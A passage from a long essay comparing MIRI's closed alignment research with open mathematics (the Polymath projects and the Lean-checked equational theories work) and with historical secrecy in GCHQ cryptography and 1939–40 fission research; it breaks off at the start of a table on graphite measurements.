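More of the year's work had stayed private than Garrabrant expected, so these low grades are not evidence that open research was failing. MIRI also warned against using them to judge its overall progress. It made no predictions for 2019 because it could not tell what it would decide to disclose. The policy therefore also ended a useful exercise in which a research leader stated his expectations in advance and let outsiders see how far off he was.

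MIRI considered two frameworks its most interesting public work of 2020. One, Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, concerns where an agent ends and its environment begins. The usual model assumes a fixed agent that receives inputs and sends outputs. A Cartesian frame is more like a table in which each row is something the agent might do, each column is a way the rest of the world might be, and each cell is the resulting outcome. Many tables can describe the same situation. The agent might be a company in one table and a single employee in another, with the rest of the company as part of the environment. Garrabrant used such tables to study how one agent can be part of another.

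Infra-Bayesianism, by Kosoy and Alex Appel, deals with a reasoner whose list of possible worlds may not include the real one. The reasoner can use a range of probabilities instead of a single one and prepare for the worst case. Suppose an agent knows only that a coin lands heads between 30% and 60% of the time. A bet that pays $10 on heads is worth at least 0.3 × $10 = $3 on average. A bet that pays $10 on tails is worth at least 0.4 × $10 = $4, so the agent prefers tails. It doesn't need to know the exact probability of heads, as long as that probability lies within the range. Kosoy hoped that this would let researchers apply the mathematics of learning to problems that had seemed beyond it, including decision theory.

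Kosoy has described herself as a research associate who received money from MIRI but was not an employee and did not know its secrets. One of the institute's two favourite public results of 2020 therefore came partly from an outsider. In 2018 and 2019, three outside collaborators also helped a MIRI intern and Garrabrant write *Risks from Learned Optimization*, about the danger that training an AI will produce a system with goals of its own. The paper first appeared in instalments on the Alignment Forum. MIRI could not easily have recruited collaborators this way for its private programme.

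### What former staff said about secrecy

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, gave the most detailed account of what the secrecy was like for staff in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021). She recalled that by 2017 many of her colleagues were working on secret projects, about which she learned almost nothing. Managers told researchers not to ask one another what they were working on, because anyone with a secret project would have to admit having one. Researchers were supposed to describe their work to an executive, who would put people with similar projects in touch. Her account covers the period before MIRI announced its policy, so the announcement partly formalised what some staff were already doing.

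Taylor disagreed with MIRI's leaders about how soon human-level AI would arrive. She wanted to write a blog post estimating the date, but people discouraged her, saying that open discussion would make AI come sooner. In a second post that December, *Occupational Infohazards*, she said she had also felt discouraged from talking to people who doubted MIRI's claims about itself. She objected mainly that MIRI asked its staff and donors to accept extraordinary claims about its importance while keeping secret the information they would need to judge those claims. She said it also kept secret the information they would need to judge the secrecy, so an employee who thought the policy was a mistake had no way to show it.

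Taylor also wrote that the secrecy had contributed to a severe mental illness she had in 2017. Other people gave very different explanations of its causes, and their public argument could not settle which was right. Her description of the rules at work does not depend on the answer.

Soares replied that he believed Taylor was truthfully reporting what she remembered, but that she had misunderstood some of their conversations. He said such misunderstandings had been common in her last months at MIRI. He was reluctant to reply because it might discourage other former employees from criticising the institute. In one disputed conversation, Taylor understood him to say that the pieces needed to build human-level AI probably already existed and that she could work out how to combine them. Soares answered that he hadn't thought this likely and hadn't expected either of them to produce a working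 design. He recalled that the closed projects had begun because various researchers wanted them.

Readers disagreed about the rule against asking colleagues questions. One thought it was absurd, because a small group hoping to stay ahead of the rest of the world needs its members to think together. Another replied that military and intelligence organisations routinely limit what each employee knows, since even trustworthy people make mistakes. A third suggested that an organisation has to set up its rules before it has a dangerous secret, because afterwards may be too late. Both defences of the rule are good arguments for limiting access to a working design for a dangerous machine, but they are weaker when applied to a team of at most a few dozen people who were still trying to find out whether their theory made sense.

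Confidentiality continued after the 2017 programme ended. *Thomas Kwa’s MIRI research experience* (Kwa, 2023) describes a small team that Soares mentored for about four hours a day, one week in every six. In a related discussion, a LessWrong participant said they had heard that MIRI's rules were "fairly paralyzing" for some people. Soares explained that members of this team followed their own leader's judgement about what to share, not his. He added that he might have ideas that could speed up AI, but that most ideas don't work.

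### Whether secrecy caused the failure

Secrecy could have contributed to two of the three possible causes Soares gave, though he did not mention it. Outside programmers might have noticed problems with the implementation, and outside theorists might have found a flaw in the theory. If the subject was too hard, more readers would not have changed the result, though they might have persuaded MIRI to stop sooner.

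The project would have been a long shot under any policy. MIRI had only a small staff and was trying to replace the method behind nearly all recent progress in AI with something as general and much easier to understand. The public research isn't a fair comparison, because its authors could succeed by finding a useful concept or proving a theorem. That research also left its largest questions open. *Embedded Agency* set out problems in 2018, and MIRI's researchers were still proposing new frameworks for them in 2020.

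Taylor's account suggests that the new research was largely secret from the start, so there was no open phase to compare with the closed one. The failure does not disprove Soares's prediction of a net speed-up, because the team may have moved faster than it would have in public and still been too slow. MIRI also chose which results outsiders saw, and said that its public work was unrepresentative of the whole. It may have held back its best ideas because they seemed dangerous, or its worst because nobody wanted to write them up.

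Later retrospectives have added opinions but few details. In December 2025, a reader commenting on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* on the Effective Altruism Forum asked for a list of MIRI's projects and what they had cost. The reader suggested that for projects too dangerous to describe, MIRI could at least give the hours spent and say whether the work was still going on. Duncan Sabien, a MIRI employee giving his own opinion, said that MIRI kept its research closed for fear of speeding up AI, but that it didn't provide such lists because it wanted the freedom to try unusual things without justifying each one to donors.

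Sabien considered the agent foundations team an obvious success for its time. He thought a large research push that he dated to 2020 and 2021 had been "absolutely the right bet" but had produced essentially nothing. He may have meant the programme that began in 2017, although the dates don't match. He concluded that projects need an owner with a clear vision, and that small, clear projects succeed more often than large, vague ones. He admitted that these lessons might not be much help to someone deciding whether to fund MIRI.

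Another reader in the same discussion had criticised Yudkowsky partly on the basis of Facebook conversations from about 2016 to 2018. In January 2026 the reader looked up the old comments, found that he had misremembered important details and added a correction. Taylor and Soares had no comparable public record of their conversations to check.

In a 2025 LessWrong argument about MIRI's older plan to build a friendly AI, Dai said he would have been less worried if thousands of leading researchers had been able to examine the design over years or decades, as cryptographers do with new codes. He thought MIRI's need for speed and secrecy had ruled this out. Another participant had spent several hours a week with MIRI's researchers for about a decade, but said he understood the confidential years much less well than the rest.

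Clark had hoped the policy would produce data about its consequences. MIRI reported that the project had failed, which many organisations would not have done, but it didn't publish the theory, the software or an account of where they broke down. Garrabrant had posted one of his failed approaches to logical uncertainty in 2015. Researchers who want to replace gradient descent with something easier to understand have no such account of MIRI's attempt, and may spend years repeating it.

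## The Polymath projects and open mathematics

In 2011 Muehlhauser recommended the Polymath Project as a better model for research than academic journals. Its participants posted ideas in public before working them out and left the failures online, which was nearly the opposite of what MIRI later chose to do.

### Gowers's rules

On 27 January 2009 Timothy Gowers, a Cambridge mathematician and Fields medallist, asked on his blog whether mathematics could be "massively collaborative". According to *Strength in numbers* (Ball, 2014), he hoped it could because people with different knowledge and habits would try different things, and because a solution sometimes takes luck, which a larger group was more likely to have.

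Gowers posted twelve ground rules and expanded them to fifteen before work began. Comments should be short, each offering a "quantum of progress", and could be tentative or even wrong, according to the extracts in *Mathematical practice, crowdsourcing, and social machines* (2013). He also asked people not to post anything that required them to go away and calculate on paper, because he wanted participants to see how the others were thinking. Barany (2010), in *‘[B]ut this is blog maths and we’re free to make up conventions*, found that participants treated this as an aim and didn't always keep to it.

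The discussion ran in the comments on Gowers's blog and that of Terence Tao, a Fields medallist at the University of California, Los Angeles. Michael Nielsen, a pioneer of quantum computing who was writing a book on online science, set up a wiki for background material and for arguments too long for a comment. After a hundred comments, Gowers or Tao would summarise the thread and turn its loose ideas into mathematical statements, as Aron (2011) reported in *How to build the global mathematics brain*.

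### The first theorem

Gowers chose the density Hales–Jewett theorem, which concerns a version of noughts and crosses. On an ordinary 3 × 3 board, you can fill at most six squares, or two thirds of the board, without completing a line. You can do this by leaving one diagonal empty. A seventh square always completes a line, because two empty squares can't block all three rows. According to the theorem, as the board gains dimensions while its sides stay the same length, the largest share you can fill without completing a line shrinks towards zero, even if only some of the diagonals count as lines.

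Mathematicians already had a proof, but it was difficult and relied on ergodic theory, a branch of mathematics that seems to have little to do with filling in squares. Gowers wanted a more elementary proof of one special case, or an explanation of why his suggested approach could not work. He put the chance of success at "substantially less than 100%".

On 10 March Gowers announced that the participants had probably proved the whole theorem, using a different approach from the one he had suggested. Gowers and Nielsen reported in *Nature* that 27 people had written about 800 substantive comments in 37 days, totalling about 170,000 words. Open Access News' *More on the Polymath project* (2009) reprinted the figures. The computer scientists Justin Cranshaw and Aniket Kittur later analysed 1,228 comments and counted 39 contributors. Writing up the results took about six months.

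Jason Dyer, a schoolteacher in Arizona, contributed even though he could not follow all the advanced arguments. He worked on a puzzle about removing coins from a triangular grid, which he and others suspected was related to the theorem. It was not related in the way they had thought, but Aron reported that Dyer's work still contributed significantly to the final proof.

### Gaps between primes

In May 2013 Yitang Zhang of the University of New Hampshire proved that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by no more than 70 million. The twin prime conjecture is that infinitely many pairs differ by exactly 2, but before Zhang nobody had proved even that infinitely many pairs differ by less than some fixed limit without assuming another unproved conjecture. Zhang had worked alone and published little in the field for over a decade.

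His argument uses patterns such as (0, 2, 6), which stands for the numbers n, n + 2 and n + 6. The pattern (0, 2, 4) is useless because one of its three numbers is always a multiple of 3. A pattern is "admissible" if no prime divides at least one of its numbers for every n. Zhang showed that any admissible pattern with 3.5 million entries contains at least two primes for infinitely many values of n, so the gap between those primes is no larger than the width of the pattern. Other mathematicians could lower his limit on the gap by finding a narrower pattern of the same length or by proving that a shorter pattern is enough.

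People began lowering Zhang's limit at once. A commenter on MathOverflow got it down to 63,374,611 by replacing one crude estimate. Other small improvements followed, and on 30 May Scott Morrison published another on his blog, where other people began adding their own. Tao meant to spend a few minutes on the problem but kept coming back, because ten minutes' work could earn him the world record. In early June The polymath blog (2013) proposed a formal project to lower the limit further and to understand Zhang's argument.

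| Date | Proven limit | Main source of the improvement |
|---|---|---|
| May 2013 | 70,000,000 | Zhang |
| 30 May 2013 | 59,470,640 | Morrison and earlier commenters |
| 4 June 2013 | 4,802,222 | Online collaboration |
| End of June 2013 | below 7,000 | Polymath |
| 27 July 2013 | 4,680 | Polymath |
| November 2013 | 600 | James Maynard |
| By early May 2014 | 246 | Polymath, with Maynard |

*The "bounded gaps between primes" Polymath project* (Polymath, 2014), a retrospective by participants, describes how they divided themselves into five groups, which Tao compared to a factory production line. Two groups improved Zhang's estimates of how evenly the primes are spread, and a third combined the estimates. A fourth used the result to work out how few entries a pattern could have, and the fifth looked for the narrowest pattern with that many entries. An advance by any group soon lowered the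 limit on the gap between primes. Tao recalled in *Closing Prime Gap*, a magazine article, that the limit sometimes fell every thirty minutes. By the end of July a pattern needed only 632 entries.

The finished paper was 163 pages long, three times the length of Zhang's. During the research, nobody had needed to keep all of it in mind.

People outside the project also gave it their results. Thomas Engelsma opened a database of narrow patterns he had computed more than ten years earlier. Philippe Michel and three colleagues contributed a better way to handle one of Zhang's estimates. Michel thought they would never have dared to publish such a technical improvement, and would probably have forgotten it, without an open project to send it to.

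### Maynard's idea

Maynard, a young researcher in Montreal, read some of the project's posts but tried not to work on anything too close to it, because he didn't want to compete. He later went back to ideas he had set aside several months earlier and saw how to overcome the obstacle that had stopped him. His method was simpler than Zhang's and lowered the limit to 600. It didn't need the estimates of how the primes are spread, which had been the hardest part of both Zhang's proof and the project's work. Tao had begun to reach similar conclusions independently.

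The two largest advances came from Zhang and Maynard, each working alone. The project worked out how far Zhang's idea would go, then did the same for Maynard's. With Maynard taking part, it cut the limit on gaps between primes from 600 to 246. Green (2014) recorded an intermediate limit of 252 in *Bounded gaps between primes*.

Participants did find one new idea of their own through public discussion in that second phase, though it was a smaller idea than Zhang's or Maynard's. They were trying to improve a smaller limit, 12, which Maynard had proved by assuming an unproved conjecture about primes. To do this, they had to raise a number measuring their method's efficiency above 2. Over several weeks they raised it to 1.845, 1.937 and 1.951. They then found that relaxing one of the method's conditions would help more than it hurt, and the number rose to 2.018. By assuming a stronger conjecture,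 they lowered the limit to 8 and eventually to 6, the lowest that methods of this kind can reach.

### Mistakes in public

Readers of Tao's posts quickly pointed out misprints and small errors. When János Pintz released a paper improving Zhang's numbers, project members worked through it within a day or two and corrected some arithmetic. Another time, a reader recognised that the optimisation problem the project had just solved was already in an earlier paper. Pace Nielsen, a mathematician at Brigham Young University, realised one morning that a construction the project was attempting would contradict a known limit on such methods.

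Contributors also had to make their mistakes in public. Gergely Harcos, a professor in Budapest, posted several "proofs" of an inequality before learning it was false. He said he didn't regret it, because mathematicians often try things and fail. Pace Nielsen was surprised when colleagues told him how brave he was to take part. He did not yet have a permanent post, and he warned others in that position that a hiring or tenure committee might give them little credit for such work. Maynard, who gave a similar warning, posted several half-formed ideas. He later thought some of them were stupid, but believed the useful ones had helped more than a finished idea would have a few days later.

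Emmanuel Kowalski, a number theorist in Zurich, checked every line of the first long paper. He found one minor mathematical mistake, and the journal's referees then found a few more. Kowalski thought this was remarkably few and gave Tao's leadership some of the credit. He feared that a paper of the same length could have serious errors if people wrote its sections separately and didn't fully understand one another's parts.

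Readers also tested outsiders' claims. When Vinay Deolalikar announced a proof that P does not equal NP, a famous conjecture in computer science, mathematicians examined it on the Polymath wiki and largely agreed that its errors probably could not be fixed.

### Who did the work

Gowers had expected dozens of contributors to the first project. *The Polymath project* (Nielsen, 2009) reports him as saying that the number had settled down to a handful, all of whom he already knew.

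*A collaborative path to scientific discovery* (Gargiulo, Castaldo and colleagues, 2021) studied all the posts in five projects that had led to published papers. In four of them, the most active 10% of contributors wrote about 80% of the posts. In the other, the most active 20% did. The projects had between 57 and 199 contributors, so 10% was about 6 to 20 people. The core group of an open project could be about as small as one of MIRI's closed workshops, but nobody had to choose its members in advance. Kowalski said the work felt much like an ordinary collaboration, except that anyone could join at any time.

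The same study found that each person wrote more on days when more people took part. When the number of contributors doubled, there were about 2.75 times as many posts, or nearly 40% more per person. Gargiulo and colleagues concluded that occasional contributors made the core more productive. They may be right, but an exciting result would also have drawn visitors and given the regulars more to discuss, and more posts do not necessarily mean faster progress.

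They also looked for posts that introduced mathematical terms reused in later posts. In three projects, the most active contributors wrote more than their share of these posts, while in Polymath5 the occasional contributors did. The method can detect a change of subject but not whether it was a good one.

*The polymath project* (Cranshaw and Kittur, 2011) measured a comment's importance partly by whether it led to a milestone in the proof and partly by how much discussion it prompted. According to the account in *Using crowdsourced mathematics to understand mathematical practice* (Pease, Martin and colleagues, 2020), some people who wrote very little made important comments, and senior academics did no better than junior ones. But the core members had all joined very early. Once hundreds of technical comments had accumulated, newcomers had to read them to learn what was going on.

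Many potential contributors did not hear of the project in time to take part. Barany was studying the history of mathematics at Cambridge, where Gowers was running the project, but learned of it only in July, four months after the proof. He also pointed out that the format disadvantaged ideas that were hard to explain in a blog comment. Gowers and Tao decided which ideas received attention, largely through their frequent comments.

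Harder problems may leave even more of the work to a few people. In *Internet Collaboration on Extremely Difficult Problems*, Kloumann, Tan and colleagues compared research projects with short ones in which many of the same people solved problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. Activity was considerably more concentrated in the research projects. They also warned that the rule favouring quick, small comments may have made the collaboration less natural for mathematicians who normally think for a long time before writing.

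Silent readers gained something too. Andrew Gibson, an undergraduate in Memphis, started a weekly seminar with classmates to learn the background to Zhang's proof. They didn't understand most of it and never commented. *CrowdMath* (2026) describes a programme in which students take a more active part. MIT's PRIMES programme and the Art of Problem Solving, a mathematics education company, started it in 2016. Each year the organisers choose a few unsolved problems that students have a reasonable chance of making progress on.

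### Why many projects stalled

By early 2014 there had been nine numbered projects. Gil Kalai, an Israeli mathematician who ran some of them, told Ball that the fourth and seventh had led to interesting results, and the third and fifth to interesting approaches. The second, sixth and ninth had barely started. The fourth aimed to find large primes faster than any known method, but produced only a modest partial result.

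Tao said that projects which seemed to need a new idea had not done very well. Participants would collect the known techniques, work out why each one failed, suggest a few speculative alternatives and get stuck. He also thought a project needed a leader willing to put a lot of time into organising it, and few people were. Gowers and Tao had started all but two of the projects.

Barany blamed the failures of Polymath projects on a loss of participants, while Pease and colleagues blamed a lack of mathematical breakthroughs rather than the format. These explanations are hard to separate, since people tend to leave when they run out of ideas. The participation studies can't settle the question, because Cranshaw and Kittur looked only at the first project, and Gargiulo and colleagues looked only at projects that ended in publication.

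A stalled project could still be useful to someone else. A mathematician used ideas from the seventh project in a separate paper, with permission. The fifth contributed to Tao's 2015 proof of the Erdős discrepancy problem, according to the HLF Foundation's *Doing maths on the internet*. Gowers was about to declare the ninth a failure when Pavel Pudlák, in Prague, sent him a proof that one of the statements Gowers had hoped to disprove was true. The proof apparently closed off Gowers's route, but he preferred knowing that to wasting more time on it.

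### Proofs that a computer checks

Kowalski's fear about long papers by loosely connected authors is much less serious if a computer checks every step. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025) reports a collaboration that worked this way. Participants studied simple laws about an operation ∘ that combines two things into one, such as the commutative law, x ∘ y = y ∘ x, and the associative law, (x ∘ y) ∘ z = x ∘ (y ∘ z). They wanted to know which laws imply which others.

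Rock, paper, scissors shows that the commutative law does not imply the associative law. Let x ∘ y be the winner when x plays y, or x if they are the same. The order of the players makes no difference, so the commutative law holds. But (rock ∘ paper) ∘ scissors is paper ∘ scissors, which is scissors, while rock ∘ (paper ∘ scissors) is rock ∘ scissors, which is rock.

The project covered 4,694 laws. Asking whether each one implies each of the others gives 4,694 × 4,693 = 22,028,942 questions. Participants answered them in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The computer would have taken far too long to process 22 million separate theorems, so participants proved 10,657 implications and 586,925 failures of implication, and the rest followed by logic. If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C, and if A implies B but not C, then B can't imply C. They used a special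 label for results proved informally but not yet written in Lean.

Participants can use a stranger's result as soon as Lean accepts the proof, whereas someone has to understand an argument on a blog before anyone else can rely on it. The proof may even come from another program. *Lattice of 456 semigroup varieties from equations of order up to 4* (2026), a later study of associative laws, used the project's tools to translate proofs from Vampire, an automatic theorem prover, into Lean. It also identified a step that nobody had formalised.

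By late 2026, mathematicians who worked this way no longer had to check proofs for false steps, but they still had to make sure that the formal statement meant what they intended. Lean would have accepted the trivial theorem in MIRI's 2013 draft because it was true, even though it did not mean what its authors intended.

People also have to find out whether a result is new, and AI has begun to help with that. Thomas Bloom's public index of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős listed 685 of 1,105 as open at the end of October 2025. In a chapter of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke reported finding published solutions to ten problems that the index had not marked as solved, and noteworthy partial progress on ten more. Mathematicians had wasted considerable effort on problems already solved in papers that were hard to find.

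### What carries over to agent foundations

Andrew Sutherland, who worked on narrow patterns for the prime gaps project, listed four things that had made it suitable for Polymath: the problem was famous, progress was easy to measure, the work split into nearly independent parts, and Tao was a very good leader. Agent foundations had few of these advantages. Nobody could measure progress towards a theory of rational choice with a single number, and people who agreed about every calculation in counterfactual mugging still disagreed about whether to pay. Number theorists also had thousands of trained colleagues around the world who might take an interest, and nobody worried that a better bound on prime gaps would help someone build dangerous AI.

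Polymath could divide the work because Zhang's proof already had parts that different groups could improve. In agent foundations, somebody usually has to state the problem precisely first, as Yudkowsky did with the Löb problem, and Polymath offers little evidence about how to do that in public. A proof checker such as Lean can confirm that a theorem about agents follows from a definition of "agent", but people still have to decide whether the definition is any good.

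Open work can succeed once someone has extracted a precise question, even if the larger subject remains vague. Kramár could answer Garrabrant's forecasting puzzle although nobody yet had a satisfactory theory of logical uncertainty. Another such question concerned Slepnev's programs that cooperate by finding proofs. Dyer's coin puzzle suggests that a precise question can be worth posting even if it turns out to be less connected to the main problem than people hoped.

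The first Polymath project avoided the unsummarised transcripts that Shah complained about because Gowers and Tao regularly summarised the discussion. Such summaries would be useful in any long discussion, but writing them took a great deal of time, and most of LessWrong's contributors were volunteers with other work to do. A record of which approaches failed, and why, is also worth keeping even when nobody can yet say what success would look like.

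Kalai wanted to see a Polymath devoted to building a theory instead of solving a stated problem. It would run longer and less intensely, and people could join or leave as they liked. LessWrong's decision theory discussions from 2009 to 2011 came close to this, but they had no equivalent of Gowers or Tao to decide every hundred comments what the participants had learned.

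## Secret research in cryptography and nuclear physics

Government cryptographers follow nearly the opposite rules from Polymath's contributors. James Ellis wrote in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that most scientists' work becomes valuable when they publish it, but a cipher is most valuable when opponents know least about it. Cryptographers therefore work in closed groups large enough for members to check each other's ideas. Ellis belonged to one at GCHQ, the British agency that intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own. In the early 1970s he and two colleagues discovered public-key cryptography, which most internet security now relies on. The public did not learn of their work until 1997.

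### Encryption without a shared secret

In ordinary encryption, the sender and the recipient have to agree on a secret key in advance. By the 1960s, the armed forces were having trouble managing all these keys, but everyone, including Ellis, assumed there was no alternative. If the recipient knows nothing that an eavesdropper doesn't, it is hard to see how only the recipient could read the message.

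Ellis changed his mind after finding a wartime report from Bell Telephone that described a way to protect phone calls. The recipient adds noise to the line while the sender speaks, then subtracts it. An eavesdropper can't subtract it, because only the recipient knows the noise. The callers need no shared secret, because the recipient helps to disguise the message. Ellis wondered in bed one night whether written messages could work the same way, and within minutes he had proved that they could in principle.

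His proof imagines three enormous tables that anyone may see:

1. The recipient picks a random number, k, looks it up in the first table and sends the result, x.
2. The sender looks up x and the message together in the second table and sends back the result, z.
3. The recipient looks up z and k together in the third table and finds the message.

If the tables are large and random enough, nobody can work backwards from x to k, and the third table is useless without k. Such tables would be impossibly large, so GCHQ needed a calculation that did the same job. Ellis reported his proof inside the agency in January 1970. He was weak in number theory and left the practical method to others, whose ideas turned out to be flawed.

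Clifford Cocks joined GCHQ in 1973 after giving up a doctorate in number theory at Oxford. In the Chalkdust interview *In conversation with Clifford Cocks*, he recalled that some colleagues had thought Ellis's idea was "crazy". His mentor described it to him as a mathematical problem, and he worked out the basis of a solution at home that night, within six weeks of starting the job. Singh wrote in *Unsung Heroes of Cryptography* that this took Cocks less than an hour.

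Cocks set out his method in *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'* (1973). The recipient chooses two prime numbers and announces only their product. Suppose the primes are 3 and 11, the product is 33 and the message is the number 2. The sender raises 2 to the power 33, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, which is 8. The recipient raises 8 to the power 7, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 2, the original message. The 7 works because 7 × 33 = 231, which is one more than a multiple of both 2 and 10, the numbers obtained by subtracting one from each prime. Anyone who knows the primes can find this 7 easily. An eavesdropper has to factor 33 first, which is easy here but extremely hard when the primes are large.

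GCHQ had waited nearly four years for a solution that a suitable person found in an evening. Much of the delay arose because so few people had heard the question. If it had been published, a number theorist might have seen it much sooner. Wording the question precisely also helped, as it did when Kramár answered Garrabrant's forecasting puzzle.

Within a couple of months Malcolm Williamson, a childhood friend of Cocks who also worked at GCHQ, found a different method, and later a simpler one. In the simpler method, two people agree publicly on a number x and a large modulus q, and each picks a secret number, a or b. One sends the remainder when x<sup>a</sup> is divided by q, and the other does the same with x<sup>b</sup>. Each raises the number they receive to their own secret power and takes the remainder again, so both get the remainder of x<sup>ab</sup>, which they can use as a key.

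GCHQ shared Cocks's idea with allied agencies but didn't use it. In the 1970s it would have needed special hardware and would still have been very slow. GCHQ had wanted to save money on supplying keys, and Cocks agreed with the agency that his method would cost too much.

### What people outside GCHQ added

Whitfield Diffie, Martin Hellman and Ralph Merkle developed the idea at American universities without knowing about GCHQ's work. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT then devised RSA, a slightly more general form of Cocks's method. The dates below come from Ellis's history and its references.

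| Idea | Written down at GCHQ | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption without a shared secret is possible | January 1970 | First half of 1976 |
| A method based on the difficulty of factorising | November 1973 | April 1977 |
| Agreeing on a key by exchanging powers | August 1976 | November 1976 |
| Methods based on the "knapsack" problem | Not anticipated | October 1977 |

Researchers outside the agency took about a year to get from the published idea to RSA, while GCHQ took 46 months to get from Ellis's proof to Cocks's note. This is only one comparison, and Diffie and Hellman may have stated the problem in a more usable form than Ellis did. But the difference fits the view that GCHQ's main difficulty was finding the right person.

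The public researchers also looked for other uses. The most important was the digital signature, which proves who wrote a message. In the example above, the owner of the primes can sign the number 2 by raising it to the power 7, dividing by 33 and taking the remainder, 29. Anyone can raise 29 to the power 33, divide by 33 and get 2 as the remainder, but only someone who can work out the secret 7 could have produced 29. Cocks's 1973 mathematics was enough to do this. According to Schneier, in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, signatures never occurred to the British, because people protecting a military network don't face the problems of businesses and strangers.

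Schneier also argued that GCHQ had not seen its discovery as a solution to key management. He was probably wrong, since Ellis and Cocks both said that key management was the reason for the work. His point about signatures is more convincing, and it suggests that secrecy limited which problems the agency worked on. GCHQ investigated what its customers needed. Once the idea was public, people with other needs could take it up. A U.S. Department of Defense profile of Diffie credits him with creating a new field of research.

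Openness also produced weaker work. Merkle and Hellman's knapsack method, the first of its kind to appear in public, relied on the difficulty of choosing items that add up to a given total. Ellis judged the security of such methods weak and remarked drily that academics had proposed many schemes and "sometimes" analysed them. Still, GCHQ could learn from any public attack on RSA whether its own nearly identical method was safe.

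Cocks learned about RSA by chance from *Scientific American*. He had too little time to keep up with academic research. When he became GCHQ's chief mathematician, he funded research posts at universities and helped set up an institute in Bristol where academics spend half their time on the agency's problems. GCHQ could recruit people like him because few other employers offered anything close to pure mathematics, but it still needed universities to train its recruits and bring in new ideas.

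In 1997 GCHQ declassified Cocks's work on public-key cryptography because he was due to give a talk on the subject and expected questions about his part in its early history. Rumours about it had circulated for years. Diffie accepted that GCHQ had made the discovery in parallel, according to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*.

Cocks found GCHQ more collaborative than a university, where people hesitate to present a half-finished idea at a seminar. People at GCHQ wanted a solution and didn't much care whose it was. But his colleagues could test an encryption method by checking that it recovered the original message and by trying to break it. Alignment theorists had no such test for a theory of rational choice, and an idea that most of their colleagues thought crazy might have been wrong.

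### Szilard's attempt to stop publication

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, began thinking about nuclear chain reactions in 1933, five years before anyone discovered fission. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* reports that in 1935 Szilard proposed that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with one another. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction would not work, and they were right about the versions he then had in mind.

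In January 1939, Szilard heard in New York that a neutron could split a uranium nucleus. If each split released enough new neutrons, they could split more nuclei, and the reaction might grow into an explosion. He asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep the research secret. Fermi answered, "Nuts!" He thought a chain reaction unlikely. Both men wanted to be cautious, but Fermi took that to mean playing down the possibility and Szilard took it to mean assuming the worst.

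On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris, explaining the danger and saying that a cable might follow. Two days later Fermi wrote to him and mentioned his own work on fission but not secrecy, which gave the French good reason to expect Fermi to publish first. No cable came for weeks, so in March the French group published its finding that fission releases neutrons.

The Columbia physicists had found the same thing and estimated about two neutrons per fission. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops marched into what was left of Czechoslovakia. Three days later Szilard and Edward Teller persuaded Fermi to ask the journal to wait. Fermi still disliked the idea but said he would go along with the majority.

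At the end of March Victor Weisskopf, a friend of one of Joliot-Curie's colleagues, cabled a full proposal to Paris. Authors would send their papers to journals as usual, to establish who had been first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Two leading British physicists and a rival group in Washington agreed to help.

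The French refused. They believed in the free exchange of science, and they needed to publish first to raise money for nuclear power, which they expected long before a bomb. They also doubted that everyone would keep a pact that seemed to come from two refugees with little influence at Columbia, or that copies sent around four countries would stay out of German hands. A news agency had wrongly reported that the Washington group had already announced the French result, so the secret seemed to be out. On 7 April Joliot-Curie cabled that he wanted "to publish now".

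In their next paper, his group estimated that each fission released between three and four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper persuaded many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. Scientists in Britain and Germany soon wrote to their governments, and Soviet scientists may have done so for the same reason.

Szilard thought the Americans should have kept withholding their papers even without the French. He reasoned that they could have read Joliot-Curie's results while Joliot-Curie couldn't read theirs, and that Joliot-Curie would eventually have had to join. George Pegram, the senior physicist who had to decide for Columbia, thought this was hopeless and allowed the papers to be published. He did not know how many other laboratories had already agreed to withhold theirs.

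### How the physicists managed it in 1940

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but Americans continued. A US government committee on uranium met rarely. At one of its meetings, in April 1940, an admiral suggested that the scientists censor themselves. Szilard had already asked the *Physical Review* to hold back his paper on how to build a reactor.

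In May Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that uranium in a reactor would turn into a new element capable of fission, later named plutonium. Turner had described the easiest route to a bomb without realising it. Szilard persuaded him to delay publication. But on 15 June two Berkeley physicists published the first step of the same process, because they had not seen its connection with fission. Scientists as far away as Britain protested.

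Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, then persuaded journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee before printing them. Its members mailed the papers to one another, released the harmless ones and showed the rest only to a limited number of researchers. Within weeks the committee controlled all American publication on fission.

Younger physicists had told Szilard that they could not make their names without publishing, and he had suggested paying them extra. Breit's plan dealt with this objection by promising that the papers would eventually appear with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. By June 1940 France was also collapsing, and physicists who had rejected secrecy six months earlier had changed their minds.

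The arrangement worked because a few editors handled nearly all the important papers. Alignment theorists could post their work on a blog, and their field had no comparable committee. The cases of Turner and the Berkeley authors also show that researchers can easily misjudge the danger of their own results, even in nuclear physics, where people could say which facts a bomb-maker needed. Dai and Soares were worried about theories whose practical uses, if any, nobody could yet describe.

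### The graphite measurements

The best-known argument that this secrecy mattered concerns graphite. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. Two candidates are graphite, which is a form of carbon, and heavy water, which is made with a rare form of hydrogen.

In the spring of 1940 Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish the figure, but Pegram also asked him to keep it secret. In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen in Heidelberg measured a much higher value, and the German project relied on heavy water, which it could never get enough of. Weart suggested that publishing Fermi's figure could have corrected the Germans' error and might even have changed the course of the war.

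Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024) dispute most of this in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*. They compared the two countries' reports and corrected the measurements with modern data. The figures below are in millibarns, a measure of how likely a nucleus is to absorb a neutron.

| Material | Wartime value | Corrected value |
|---|---|---|
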